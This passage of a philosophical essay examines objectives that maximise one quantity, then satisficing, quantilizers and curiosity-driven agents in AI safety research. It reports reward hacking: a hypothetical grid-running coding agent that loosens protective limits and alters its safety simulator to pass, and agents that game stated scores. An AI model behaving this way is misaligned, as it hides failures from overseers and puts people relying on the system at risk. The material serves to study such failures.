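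The comparison with a single-quantity objective fails here. Theism includes a claim about who made the world and why, which gives believers a reason to expect hidden goods. Utilitarianism and the ethics of complexity include no such claim, and nobody arranges consequences so that the decent act always produces the highest total. Being certain that only welfare matters is no evidence that there will be more welfare if the sheriff refuses to frame an innocent man, just as a coach who is certain that the tallest candidate should join the basketball team can't infer from this who is tallest.

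The difference grows with the number of cases. Oliveira argues in *Sceptical Theism and the Paradox of Evil* that the problem of evil keeps its force even if sceptical theism is true, because there are so many apparently pointless evils. Suppose critics have 20 counterexamples to an objective, and in each there is a 90% chance that some hidden effect removes the conflict. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 20 conflicts are removed is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. A theist can reply that the cases aren't independent, since one good God would have a reason for every evil, whereas the maximiser needs a hidden effect to happen to remove the conflict in each case separately.

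### Bluebirds and widowbirds

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm". Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's caricature of a follower of Leibniz, thinks that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Gould and Lewontin complained that many biologists assumed every trait was an adaptation. They said that when one adaptive explanation failed, these biologists proposed another or assumed that an undiscovered one must exist.

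One of Gould and Lewontin's examples concerned mountain bluebirds. David Barash had placed a stuffed male near two nests and found that the resident males attacked it, and their own mates, more before the eggs were laid than afterwards. He took this as an adaptation against raising another male's chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might simply have got used to the dummy. Other researchers then tried a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds and found no such behaviour. They suggested that replacement mates were scarce in this species, so males did better to keep the mates they had. The theory thus seemed to fit whether or not the behaviour occurred.

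Ernst Mayr replied for the adaptationists in 1983 that trying a second hypothesis when the first fails is normal science. That is fair as long as each hypothesis can fail too. Researchers could test the suggestion about scarce mates by removing some females and timing how long the males take to find new ones. In a 1982 experiment, Malte Andersson cut the long tails of some male widowbirds and glued the extra pieces onto others. The males with lengthened tails attracted more females than those with short or normal ones. If the females had ignored tail length, that would have been evidence against the theory that their preferences explain the long tails.

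Appealing to a hidden benefit is as legitimate in ethics as in biology if the benefit is named and tested in this way. But biologists also have a general reason to look for hidden uses, because natural selection tends to remove traits that burden an organism and have no use. This reason is weaker than the theist's, since chance and the way bodies develop also shape organisms, but it rests on a process we can observe.

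Customs may go through a similar process. A society that allowed its officials to frame people might fall apart, so rules that have lasted for centuries may well have benefits nobody has noticed. But this process favours rules that survive and spread, including those that allowed slavery for thousands of years, whether or not they increase welfare or complexity.

### From a trend to a duty

Other writers claim that history is moving towards more of the quantity, and that we should help it along. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer described evolution as a change from uniformity to organised variety, and in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he treated good conduct as the more evolved kind. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought that matter was becoming more complex and more conscious and would culminate in an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. Teilhard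 could therefore appeal to God, as Leibniz did, but most later writers in this tradition can't.

The futurist John Smart, who founded a research community on cosmic evolution with Vidal, believes that networks of people and machines become more ethical as they become more complex. He admits that there is little scientific evidence for or against this. He writes that "[w]ell-built networks, not individuals or even groups, always progress." When a reader brought up the fall of the Western Roman Empire, from which recovery took over a thousand years, Smart answered that the network didn't fall much, only the particular organisations and priorities that made up Rome. This is hard to distinguish from the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised. Smart needs to say what would count against his theory if the collapse of Rome doesn't.

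Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological progress. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, give it a basis in physics. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, whom Bankless describes as a physicist and AI startup founder. Jezos and bayeslord argue that thermodynamics makes futures more probable when matter in them captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency. They want to follow "the 'will of the universe'" and speed the process up, and they describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

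They use this faith much as Leibniz used his belief in God. For instance, they see no need to worry that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will replace us, because conscious ones would have a thermodynamic advantage. This may be true, but they give no evidence for it. Even if the physics is right, it favours whatever captures energy and spreads, which can include parasites.

A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* objected with the story of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Jezos and bayeslord could answer that a civilisation that cures cancer will capture more energy than one that doesn't. But if the patient is ninety and will never work again, they would have to find some further benefit in treating her or accept that the doctor may be right.

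In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that moral writers move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. We may be able to use thermodynamics to predict which futures are likely, but it doesn't follow that we should bring them about unless we also assume that what is likely is good. That assumption would be strange, since the universe will probably end in a thin, uniform state. Anyone who derives duties from the direction of history has to explain why the present rise in complexity counts and the later fall doesn't.

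G. E. Moore criticised Spencer on related grounds in *Principia Ethica* (1903). It makes sense to ask whether something more evolved is good, but not whether a bachelor is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. So "good" can't simply mean "more evolved" or "more complex".

The best reply to Moore is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could sensibly ask whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O before they knew that it was. Perhaps goodness is organised complexity in the same way. But chemists had evidence that water was H<sub>2</sub>O, because its composition explained how it behaved. The evidence in ethics would presumably be that complexity explained our considered moral judgements, including those about murderers and framed men.

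Vidal and Delahaye mostly avoid Hume's objection. They say that the extent to which evolution should inspire ethics "remains a huge debate", and they openly assume that complexity is valuable instead of inferring it from a trend. So the growth of complexity shows at most that their goal is achievable, and the case for pursuing it has to rest on something else, such as how many familiar values it recovers.

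The forum post *Open-ended ethics of phenomena (a desiderata with universal morality)* relies on judgements of this kind. It asks readers to imagine that humans are about to die out, leaving either dead matter or a universe full of diverse and sophisticated life. Most people would surely prefer the second, which fits the post's view that we should expand the possibilities open to everything that exists. It then asks whether the creatures in that universe should live in torture or in well-being. The answer is just as obvious, but diversity alone doesn't explain it, since there could be many kinds of torture. The post suggests that one might define suffering as the opposite of its goal, but this would remove the conflict only by changing what "suffering" means.

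## Whether settling for enough removes the problem

A satisficer can agree with a maximiser that more welfare or complexity is always better, but accepts any option that contains enough of it. This seems promising because the requirement to maximise is what obliges people to feed utility monsters and frame innocent men.

### Simon's searcher

The idea comes from Herbert Simon's 1955 essay "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice". According to Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Simon thought that maximising expected value takes calculating skills that no human has. He proposed that people rate each outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, then choose an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which requires no probabilities.

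Byron's example is a gambler with $10 who can keep it, bet it on a horse with a 20% chance of returning $50, or bet it on a long shot with a 4% chance of returning $250. All three options are worth $10 on average, although Byron's calculation makes keeping the money look best because it counts the lost stake twice. A satisficer can choose without calculating averages, and will back the long shot if the only satisfactory outcomes are winning more than $100 and losing the $10 after having had a chance to win. Being content with losing $10 but not with winning $40 is odd, but Simon's rule allows it.

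The rule can also tell people when to stop searching. Someone choosing a wine for dinner can buy the first suitable bottle without looking at the rest of the shop. This can look like maximising with an allowance for the cost of looking, but Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, shows that the two stopping rules differ:

- A satisficer stops when the best option found so far is good enough.
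- An optimiser who counts search costs stops when *P* × *G* − *C* is below zero, where *P* is the chance that more searching will find something better, *G* is the gain from finding it, and *C* is the cost of the search.

Suppose the best house you have seen is worth 70 to you. Another week of looking costs 3 and has a 10% chance of finding a house worth 90. The optimiser stops because the expected net gain from looking is 0.1 × 20 − 3 = −1. A satisficer who wants at least 60 also stops, but one who wants at least 80 keeps looking. Even when the optimiser and satisficer buy the same house, their reasons differ, and only the optimiser has to estimate the chance of finding a better house (*P*), the gain from finding it (*G*) and the cost of looking (*C*). One of Schmidtz's acquaintances listed the features he wanted and resolved to take the first house that had 85% of them. The first house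 he saw had 85%, so he bought it and stayed.

Schmidtz thinks that satisficing about houses and toothpaste is usually rational because it leaves time for other things, which helps one's life as a whole go as well as possible. A utilitarian can say the same about a donor who stops comparing charities after an hour. But this kind of satisficing is a way of maximising, so the objective still has all its problems. Satisficing makes a difference only if the agent settles for enough of the final quantity itself.

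Even then, "enough" may be a lot. Schmidtz points out that satisficers can have immoderate aims, such as becoming a millionaire by thirty. Someone who thought the least acceptable amount of complexity was a galaxy full of libraries would demand almost as much of us as a maximiser would.

### More permissions, no new prohibitions

The philosopher Michael Slote applied satisficing to morality in the 1980s. On his view, an act can be right even though the agent could have done something better. This fits ordinary judgements about charity. According to the encyclopedia entry *Satisficing*, most people think that giving away half your income is better than giving 5%, but not required. If morality always required the best act, nobody could do more than their duty.

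Slote's similar claim about rationality is harder to believe. In Byron's example, you have a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz, and you prefer the Zinfandel. Slote would say that you can rationally open the Shiraz if it is good enough. But if your preference already accounts for every reason you have, it's hard to see what could count in favour of the Shiraz. Moral satisficing is easier to explain, because the giver's sacrifice may be a reason not to give that the total doesn't fully reflect.

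However, a threshold only makes more acts permissible. If any option reaches it, the option with the most of the quantity does too, so a satisficer may do whatever a maximiser must do. The sheriff may refuse to frame the innocent man if refusing leaves enough welfare, but he may also frame him. Most people who object to framing him want a theory that forbids it. The repugnant conclusion also remains, because the larger population still counts as better even though nobody has to bring it about.

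### Preventing good for no reason

A simple threshold can make matters worse. *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose a lifeboat will save ten people if you leave it alone, and saving eight is enough. Under the threshold, you may damage the boat so that it saves only eight, even if you gain nothing.

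One repair is to permit a worse outcome only when a better one would require too great a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that such repairs fail too. For example, if morality can't require you to give up $100,000 to save a stranger, and only costs and outcomes matter, then it also can't require you to pass up $100,000 you could get by killing one.

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, offers what may be the best repair. It sets no level of welfare that counts as enough, and instead limits how much effort of will morality can demand. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that takes either no more effort than the limit or no more effort than the act itself. Suppose the limit is 5 in the lifeboat case:

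| Option | Effort | People saved | Permitted if eight is enough? | Permitted with an effort limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the boat | 1 | 8 | yes | no |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | yes | no |
| Throw ropes from the pier | 4 | 12 | yes | yes |
| Swim out and bring back everyone within reach | 9 | 13 | yes | yes |
| Swim out but leave one of them behind | 9 | 12 | yes | no |

The effort limit requires you at least to throw the ropes. You may choose the dangerous swim instead, but then you must save everyone you can with that much effort. Chappell's rule therefore never permits needlessly preventing good, and it explains why swimming out goes beyond duty but idly letting the boat rescue people doesn't.

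Chappell measures effort instead of cost because choices that cost the same can take different amounts of effort. Someone who sets up a large donation while sleepwalking, and has got used to the idea in a dream, may find it fairly easy not to cancel it. Deciding to make the same donation from scratch would be much harder. Measuring effort also helps with the stranger worth $100,000, because most people find it easy not to kill. For those who don't, Chappell raises the limit on required effort in proportion to how far their concern for others falls short.

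This answers Bradley's main objection, but the verdict on an act now depends on effort and moral concern as well as on the quantity. Chappell also still holds that we have most reason to maximise, and uses the limit to decide what is permissible and when people deserve blame. Any fault in the ranking of outcomes therefore remains.

The repair also gives up one advantage of a fixed threshold. A maximiser has to condemn every choice from an endless series of better and better worlds, but a satisficer with a fixed threshold can pick any world that reaches it. Chappell's rule again condemns every choice whenever the better options take no extra effort. It is hard for a rule of this kind to permit a choice from an endless series without also permitting people to leave some good undone for no reason, because stopping at an arbitrary point does exactly that.

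### Enough of a gamble

A threshold for outcomes doesn't determine which option to choose under uncertainty. The satisficer could require an option to reach the threshold on average, to be certain of reaching it, or to have a high enough chance of doing so. The satisficer could also ignore any amount above the threshold and choose the option with the highest average. The table compares these rules for a threshold of 9 units.

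| Option | Average | Average at least 9? | Certain to reach 9? | At least 90% likely to reach 9? | Average if nothing above 9 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units for certain | 8 | no | no | no | 8 |
| 9 units for certain | 9 | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| A 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> units, otherwise nothing | 10 | yes | no | no | 9 × 10<sup>−100</sup> |
| A 95% chance of 9 units and a 5% chance of losing 1,000 | −41.45 | no | no | yes | −41.45 |

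The third option will almost certainly produce nothing, but its average passes the threshold, so a satisficer who looks at averages may choose it over a guaranteed 9 units. If the only alternative is a guaranteed 8 units, which is below the threshold, the satisficer must choose the third option.

A higher threshold wouldn't help. If value has no upper limit, then for any threshold *T* and any probability *p*, however small, a chance *p* of *T*/*p* units has an expected value of *T*, which is enough. The St Petersburg prospect has infinite expected value, so it reaches every finite threshold. The dying person whom the devil tempts with longer and longer lives does slightly better as a satisficer. One more year may be enough for her, in which case she is allowed to refuse the trades, but she is also allowed to accept all 50,000.

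The other rules reject the tiny chance but have other problems. Simon's rule requires certainty, and almost nothing we do is certain to turn out well. The 90% rule ignores how bad the remaining 10% might be, so it accepts the fourth option. It also accepts each of ten independent choices that have a 90% chance of success, but rejects the ten taken together, because the chance that all of them succeed is only about 35%.

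A rule that gives no value to units above 9 still maximises a bounded value function, so distant lives can again affect what we should do here. Someone following this rule also never quite finishes, because another check that the units are really there is always worth something. For example, a 99% chance of having 9 units is worth 8.91, and a 99.9% chance is worth 8.991.

### Enough for whom?

The satisficer also has to say whether each person, each group or the whole world should have enough. Suppose 10 units of welfare are enough for one person, and the threshold for a group of three is therefore 30. If Ann has 28 and Ben and Cal have 1 each, the group has enough but two of its members don't. Thirty people with 1 unit each also reach a total of 30, so a large enough number of lives barely worth living can meet a threshold for the total. Requiring an average of 10 avoids this, but one person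 with 10 units meets that requirement as well as a billion people with 10 units each.

If each of the three has 10 units of welfare, the group has 30, but logical depth doesn't always add up this way. Two identical libraries with depths of 10 would each pass a threshold of 10 but together fail a threshold of 20. Bennett's two random-looking strings could fail separately but pass as a pair. Thresholds for the parts therefore don't determine a threshold for the whole, or the other way round.

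A threshold for the whole world violates separability in a particularly alarming way. Suppose that ten billion happy lives are enough, and that a distant galaxy already contains eleven billion. The world then has enough happy lives whatever happens on Earth, so a tyrant could kill everyone here without breaking the rule.

The threshold could instead apply to what each act adds, but then someone has to decide what counts as one act. Suppose saving ten lives is enough, and a surgeon saves six in the morning and six in the afternoon. The surgeon has done enough if the day's work counts as one act, but not if it counts as two.

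### Machines that stop at enough

In AI safety, satisficing appealed to people who feared that a machine told to make paperclips would use up the whole world to make more. A machine designed to make only nine seemed less dangerous, but Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that it might not be.

His argument concerns a machine that can rewrite itself and aims to bring the expected value of some quantity *U* to a set level. Apart from special cases, such as other agents punishing maximisers, maximising *U* gives an expected value at least as high as satisficing, which means aiming only for the set level. So whenever some plan would reach the target, becoming a maximiser would reach it too. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, becoming a maximiser is easier. The machine could also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximiser, which might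 keep increasing *U* after the target was met.

Readers objected that a machine already at its target has no reason to change. They are right, and Armstrong's title overstates the general argument, which proves only that becoming a maximiser is one acceptable option among many. This is still worrying, because the objective gives no rule for choosing among those options. Requiring the machine to stay above its target forever doesn't help much, because, as Armstrong replied, it could then blind itself or switch itself off, since its expectations can't fall if it never learns anything new.

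A reader, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer does need to change into a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them, he offers her 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which isn't enough. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect exactly 9. Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole plan in advance and sticking to it, but it would be the same plan a maximiser would choose. Applying a threshold to each decision can therefore require different choices from applying it to a whole plan, even for one person and one quantity.

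Aspiration-based designs are meant to remove the incentive to overshoot. The simplest ones in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* are meant to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target, so a maximiser that would exceed the target does not serve the machine's goal. But if the variable has no upper limit, a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 9 × 10<sup>100</sup> paperclips meets a target of 9 exactly, and the designer needs a further rule to exclude that gamble.

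### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits how unusual a machine's actions can be. Someone first specifies a trusted distribution of actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. The machine ranks these actions by how well they serve its objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its trusted probability. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a human might do.

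Let *γ*(*a*) be the trusted probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions outside the best fraction have *Q*(*a*) = 0. The others have a combined trusted probability of *q*, so their probabilities have to be scaled up by 1/*q* to add up to 1. (An action on the border may get less.) So for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any harm that the objective leaves out, measured as zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

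expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash that costs $1 billion. The expected harm is $1,000, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes at most $100,000 of expected harm, even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous. A machine that gave any action a probability above *γ*(*a*)/*q* would break this guarantee if all the harm came from that action. Within this limit, a quantilizer serves the objective as well as possible by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it can.

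This also partly answers Armstrong. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), maximising may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If a human has a one-in-a-billion chance of building an unrestrained maximiser, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so.

A quantilizer is also less likely than a maximiser to gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Such a gamble may rank first among the available actions, but the quantilizer can't choose it more than 1/*q* times as often as the trusted distribution does. This limit helps only if people rarely take such gambles. If half the actions in the trusted distribution were wild gambles, a quantilizer would probably choose one.

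The guarantee weakens quickly when the machine makes many decisions. Quantilizing ten decisions separately with *q* = 0.1 could multiply the expected harm by as much as 10<sup>10</sup>, because the harm may come from a particular combination of choices. Taylor imagines a machine that buys or sells one share every minute while another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and later runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the sequence could encode a dangerous AI. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the design to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to compute its choices, but it assumes that harms are independent, which is not true in Taylor's example.

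Ordinary actions may have enormous good and bad effects. If helping an old lady across the road changes who lives for centuries afterwards, the trusted distribution's expected harm is huge, and a bound of 1/*q* times that harm offers little protection. A human's expected harms may be balanced by equally large benefits, but the quantilizer might produce the harms without the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this precise. Suppose the hidden reward, meaning everything the designer cares about but left out of the objective, averages at least −1 over the trusted actions. If it is never positive, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 loses at most 10 on average. If it can be as high as 5, the best-ranked tenth of actions, from which the quantilizer chooses, might average −55 while the other 90% each earn 5, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−55)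 = −1. If it has no upper limit, neither does the possible loss, so unbounded value removes the quantilizer's guarantee too, and only imitating the trusted distribution exactly is safe.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, the agents that maximised the stated score gamed it. The robot, for example, got its score for leaning forward, and it fell over. Quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on hopping, with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on driving and pinball, even though pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal one, so these results don't refute the mathematics, but they suggest that the guarantee is little help in predicting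 which tasks quantilizers will do well on. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

Setting the right level of caution matters more if small errors in an objective can be disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, such errors are almost always disastrous. In the paper's model, a designer gives a machine a fixed objective that scores outcomes and only approximates what the designer wants. The machine learns how the world works and then maximises its score.

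They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One moves at random and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and skilfully pursues a random objective, so it might rearrange the whole world. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety level *s*, which lies between these two outcomes.

Let *b* be a number slightly above the average result of pursuing the best objective that contains no information about the designer's wishes. Let *p* be the highest chance that a capable machine has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for, averaged over the ways the world might be. To perform at level *s* or better, the objective must contain at least

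(1/*p*) × [*s* log<sub>2</sub>(*s*/*b*) + (1 − *s*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*))]

bits of information about what the designer wants.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose outcomes fall into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable, and the designer doesn't know which one. The machine will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the designer has to make sure that a safe outcome scores highest in a large share of the groups. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.001, this takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 billion bits in all.

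Four billion bits is half a gigabyte, which is a lot of instruction but possible to provide. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the machine might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their expectation depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other, even a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes that are equally good. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous if all the outcomes in a group were achievable in exactly the same circumstances. But a machine that can't bring about one particular world in which people flourish can often bring about a slightly different one, so a large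 group of good outcomes should be much easier to reach than any one of them. If so, the case for inevitable catastrophe would be weaker to the extent that the designer has less information to supply.

Even so, the result is a problem for a machine that maximises a quantity with a short definition. An instruction to maximise logical depth might take a few thousand bits, so it can't contain more than a few thousand bits of information about what its designer wants. Capping value doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the designer's true reward lies between −1 and 1. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that complexity is what matters, whatever the designer wants. But they also count agreement with familiar values in their theory's favour, and under these assumptions a powerful machine that followed the theory would probably destroy most of what people value.

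In another example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A less capable agent would be safer because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

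A third theorem shows that limiting capability can bring benefits as well as safety. The machine starts from a mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. It then maximises *λ* times its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from that mixture, where *λ* measures how hard it pursues the objective. Some objective and some value of *λ* give a better result than the starting mixture, however few bits the designer can supply, provided there is some chance that the policies in the mixture differ in how good they really are. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

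This design resembles a quantilizer and proposals for machines that softly maximise human power. If expected scores lie between 0 and 1, the design makes no policy more than *e<sup>λ</sup>* times as likely as before, so *λ* ≈ 2.3 gives the same tenfold limit on expected harm as *q* = 0.1. The theorem gives no method for finding a suitable *λ* or estimate of the improvement's size. The machine stays almost as useless as it began if *λ* is very small, and becomes dangerous again if *λ* is large.

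Marklund and colleagues also suggest that the machine could keep learning what the designer wants while it acts, by asking questions and receiving corrections. Their theorems cover only objectives that the designer fixes in advance, so they don't show how well this would work.

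## Experiments with agents that maximise one quantity

Researchers have built many small agents that maximise an information measure, usually to make them explore. These agents act in video games and simulated mazes. They learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one, and gradually repeat the actions that bring more reward. In most games the reward is the score. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent's own software calculates from its experience, such as the error in its prediction of what it would see next.

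### An agent in front of a television

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors should go to places it doesn't yet understand. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in 54 simulated environments, and for most of the study the agents had no other reward. In 75% of the 48 Atari games, one version of the agent scored more points than an agent acting at random, although it received no reward for points. The agents also learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suspect that designers lay out games in ways that suit curious players.

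The method has a weakness called the noisy-television problem. When the next observation is random, even a perfect predictor keeps making errors, and the agent's average reward equals the entropy of that observation. The agent therefore does best by staying with the most random thing it can find, much as maximising entropy would mean heating people to the highest possible temperature.

To test this, Burda and colleagues used a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found it. Agents that were also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the furthest room consistently. An agent rewarded only for prediction error would have had less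 reason to leave the television, because it would not also have been rewarded for reaching that room.

### Rewarding improvement

The usual remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Suppose an agent's error in one room falls from 7 to 5 to 2 to 1 as it learns, while its error in front of the television stays at 7. A reward for error would favour the television, but a reward for the fall in error would total 6 in the room and 0 at the television. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a move from what surprises the agent to "what the agent is coming to understand".

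Improvement is hard to measure when observations are noisy. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted earlier error minus the current error. In one test, a simulated car had an extra control that froze it in place and produced random readings. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent explored.

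| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Prediction error was one of the best rewards without noise but the worst with it. Noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but without noise it was well behind the leaders. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy test is also small, given that the results are averages of five runs that varied widely.

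Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing, and is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which would mean that more reward always goes with more learning. The agent could still earn more reward from one experience than from another while learning less from it.

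### The half-random grid

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested several rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each of which showed the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the grid, each cell's picture never changed. In the other half, each cell showed a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent predicted the fixed pictures.

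| What the agent sought | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| High prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |
| Error above the true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

A model that had learned nothing and guessed "half black, half white" for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The error-seeking agent therefore learned almost nothing about the learnable half of the grid. It had moved into the random half within the first few thousand steps and stayed there.

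Rewarding one-step improvement worked far better but still did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in measuring improvement from a single observation. Part of the problem is that after training on one random picture, a model predicts that picture slightly better, which looks like progress even though the next picture will be different.

Their own method measures improvement over the whole of training. If the error on a cell falls from 7 to 5 to 2 to 1, the total improvement is the first error minus the last, so the only unknown is the final error, which a second network, the critic, estimates. For a random cell, the estimate soon approaches 7.07, which leaves almost no reward. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. The grid had no walls, which made random movement unusually effective,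 and nobody has yet tested the method in a more complicated environment.

The critic estimates what this particular model will never learn, which can include patterns that aren't random. A screen showing successive digits of pi would look like noise to a model too small to find the pattern, and the agent would move on. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, which is probably true for exploration. It would be an odd measure of value, though, because whether the same screen was worth watching would depend on the agent.

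These results count as failures or successes only because the researchers wanted an accurate model of the learnable cells. The error-seeking agent did very well by its own measure. The experiment shows that maximising prediction error leads to staring at noise, but not that doing so is worthless. Such experiments can still help someone choose a measure of value, because a trained agent may find a way to raise the score that nobody had imagined.

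### What curiosity rewards still miss

Information gain is the change in an agent's beliefs after an observation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every throw of a fair die resolves uncertainty about how the die has landed, a gain of log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.6 bits. An agent rewarded for this kind of information can earn reward forever by throwing a die, so the designer has to decide what the information should be about. Rewarding only information about the rules of the environment avoids both this problem and that of television static, which teaches nothing about how a television works.

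Another remedy is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. On pure noise, the predictions eventually converge on the average and the reward disappears. *CIG* (2026) reports that a method of this kind was competitive on all six simulated control tasks, two of which included a noisy television, though other methods matched or beat it on some.

Rewarding learning progress also requires the agent to check its new predictions against events it has already seen. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that for models that learn from examples in their input without retraining, one can't in general calculate learning progress from their prediction errors alone.

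Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that imperfect measurement is not the only cause of the problem. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When an agent starts the machine, it must choose one of two modes and cannot switch later. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. Play mode never reveals this, but it keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that follow a known rule.

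An agent that inspects loses no knowledge, because it can use the known rule to generate a realistic display for itself. An agent that plays can never fully make up for skipping the inspection, because the alarm could still ring after any period of silence. Yet every agent that maximises prediction error in this setting chooses to play, as does every agent that maximises a standard bonus for rare observations over 64 steps or more.

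Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rises when one way of exploring is strictly more informative than another. Their comparison doesn't rank every pair, because two agents may each learn something the other misses. A single score has to rank such pairs or give them equal values, and the comparison doesn't determine how.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent's actions have over its future states. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. If *A* is the agent's action and *S* the resulting state, then

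empowerment = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)].

Here *H*(*S*) is the entropy of the resulting state, *H*(*S*|*A*) is the entropy that remains once the action is known, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. Someone facing four unlocked doors to four different rooms has 2 − 0 = 2 bits of empowerment. If three of the doors are locked and they can't stay put, they have none. They also have none if every door leads to one of the four rooms at random, because then *H*(*S*|*A*) is also 2. For the same reason, a television that changes by itself offers no empowerment.

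In the alarm example, an agent that maximises empowerment also skips the inspection, because pressing a button in play mode changes the digit on the display.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in larger environments. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the agents gathered wood, made tools, killed zombies and, early in training, built shelters. They completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards.

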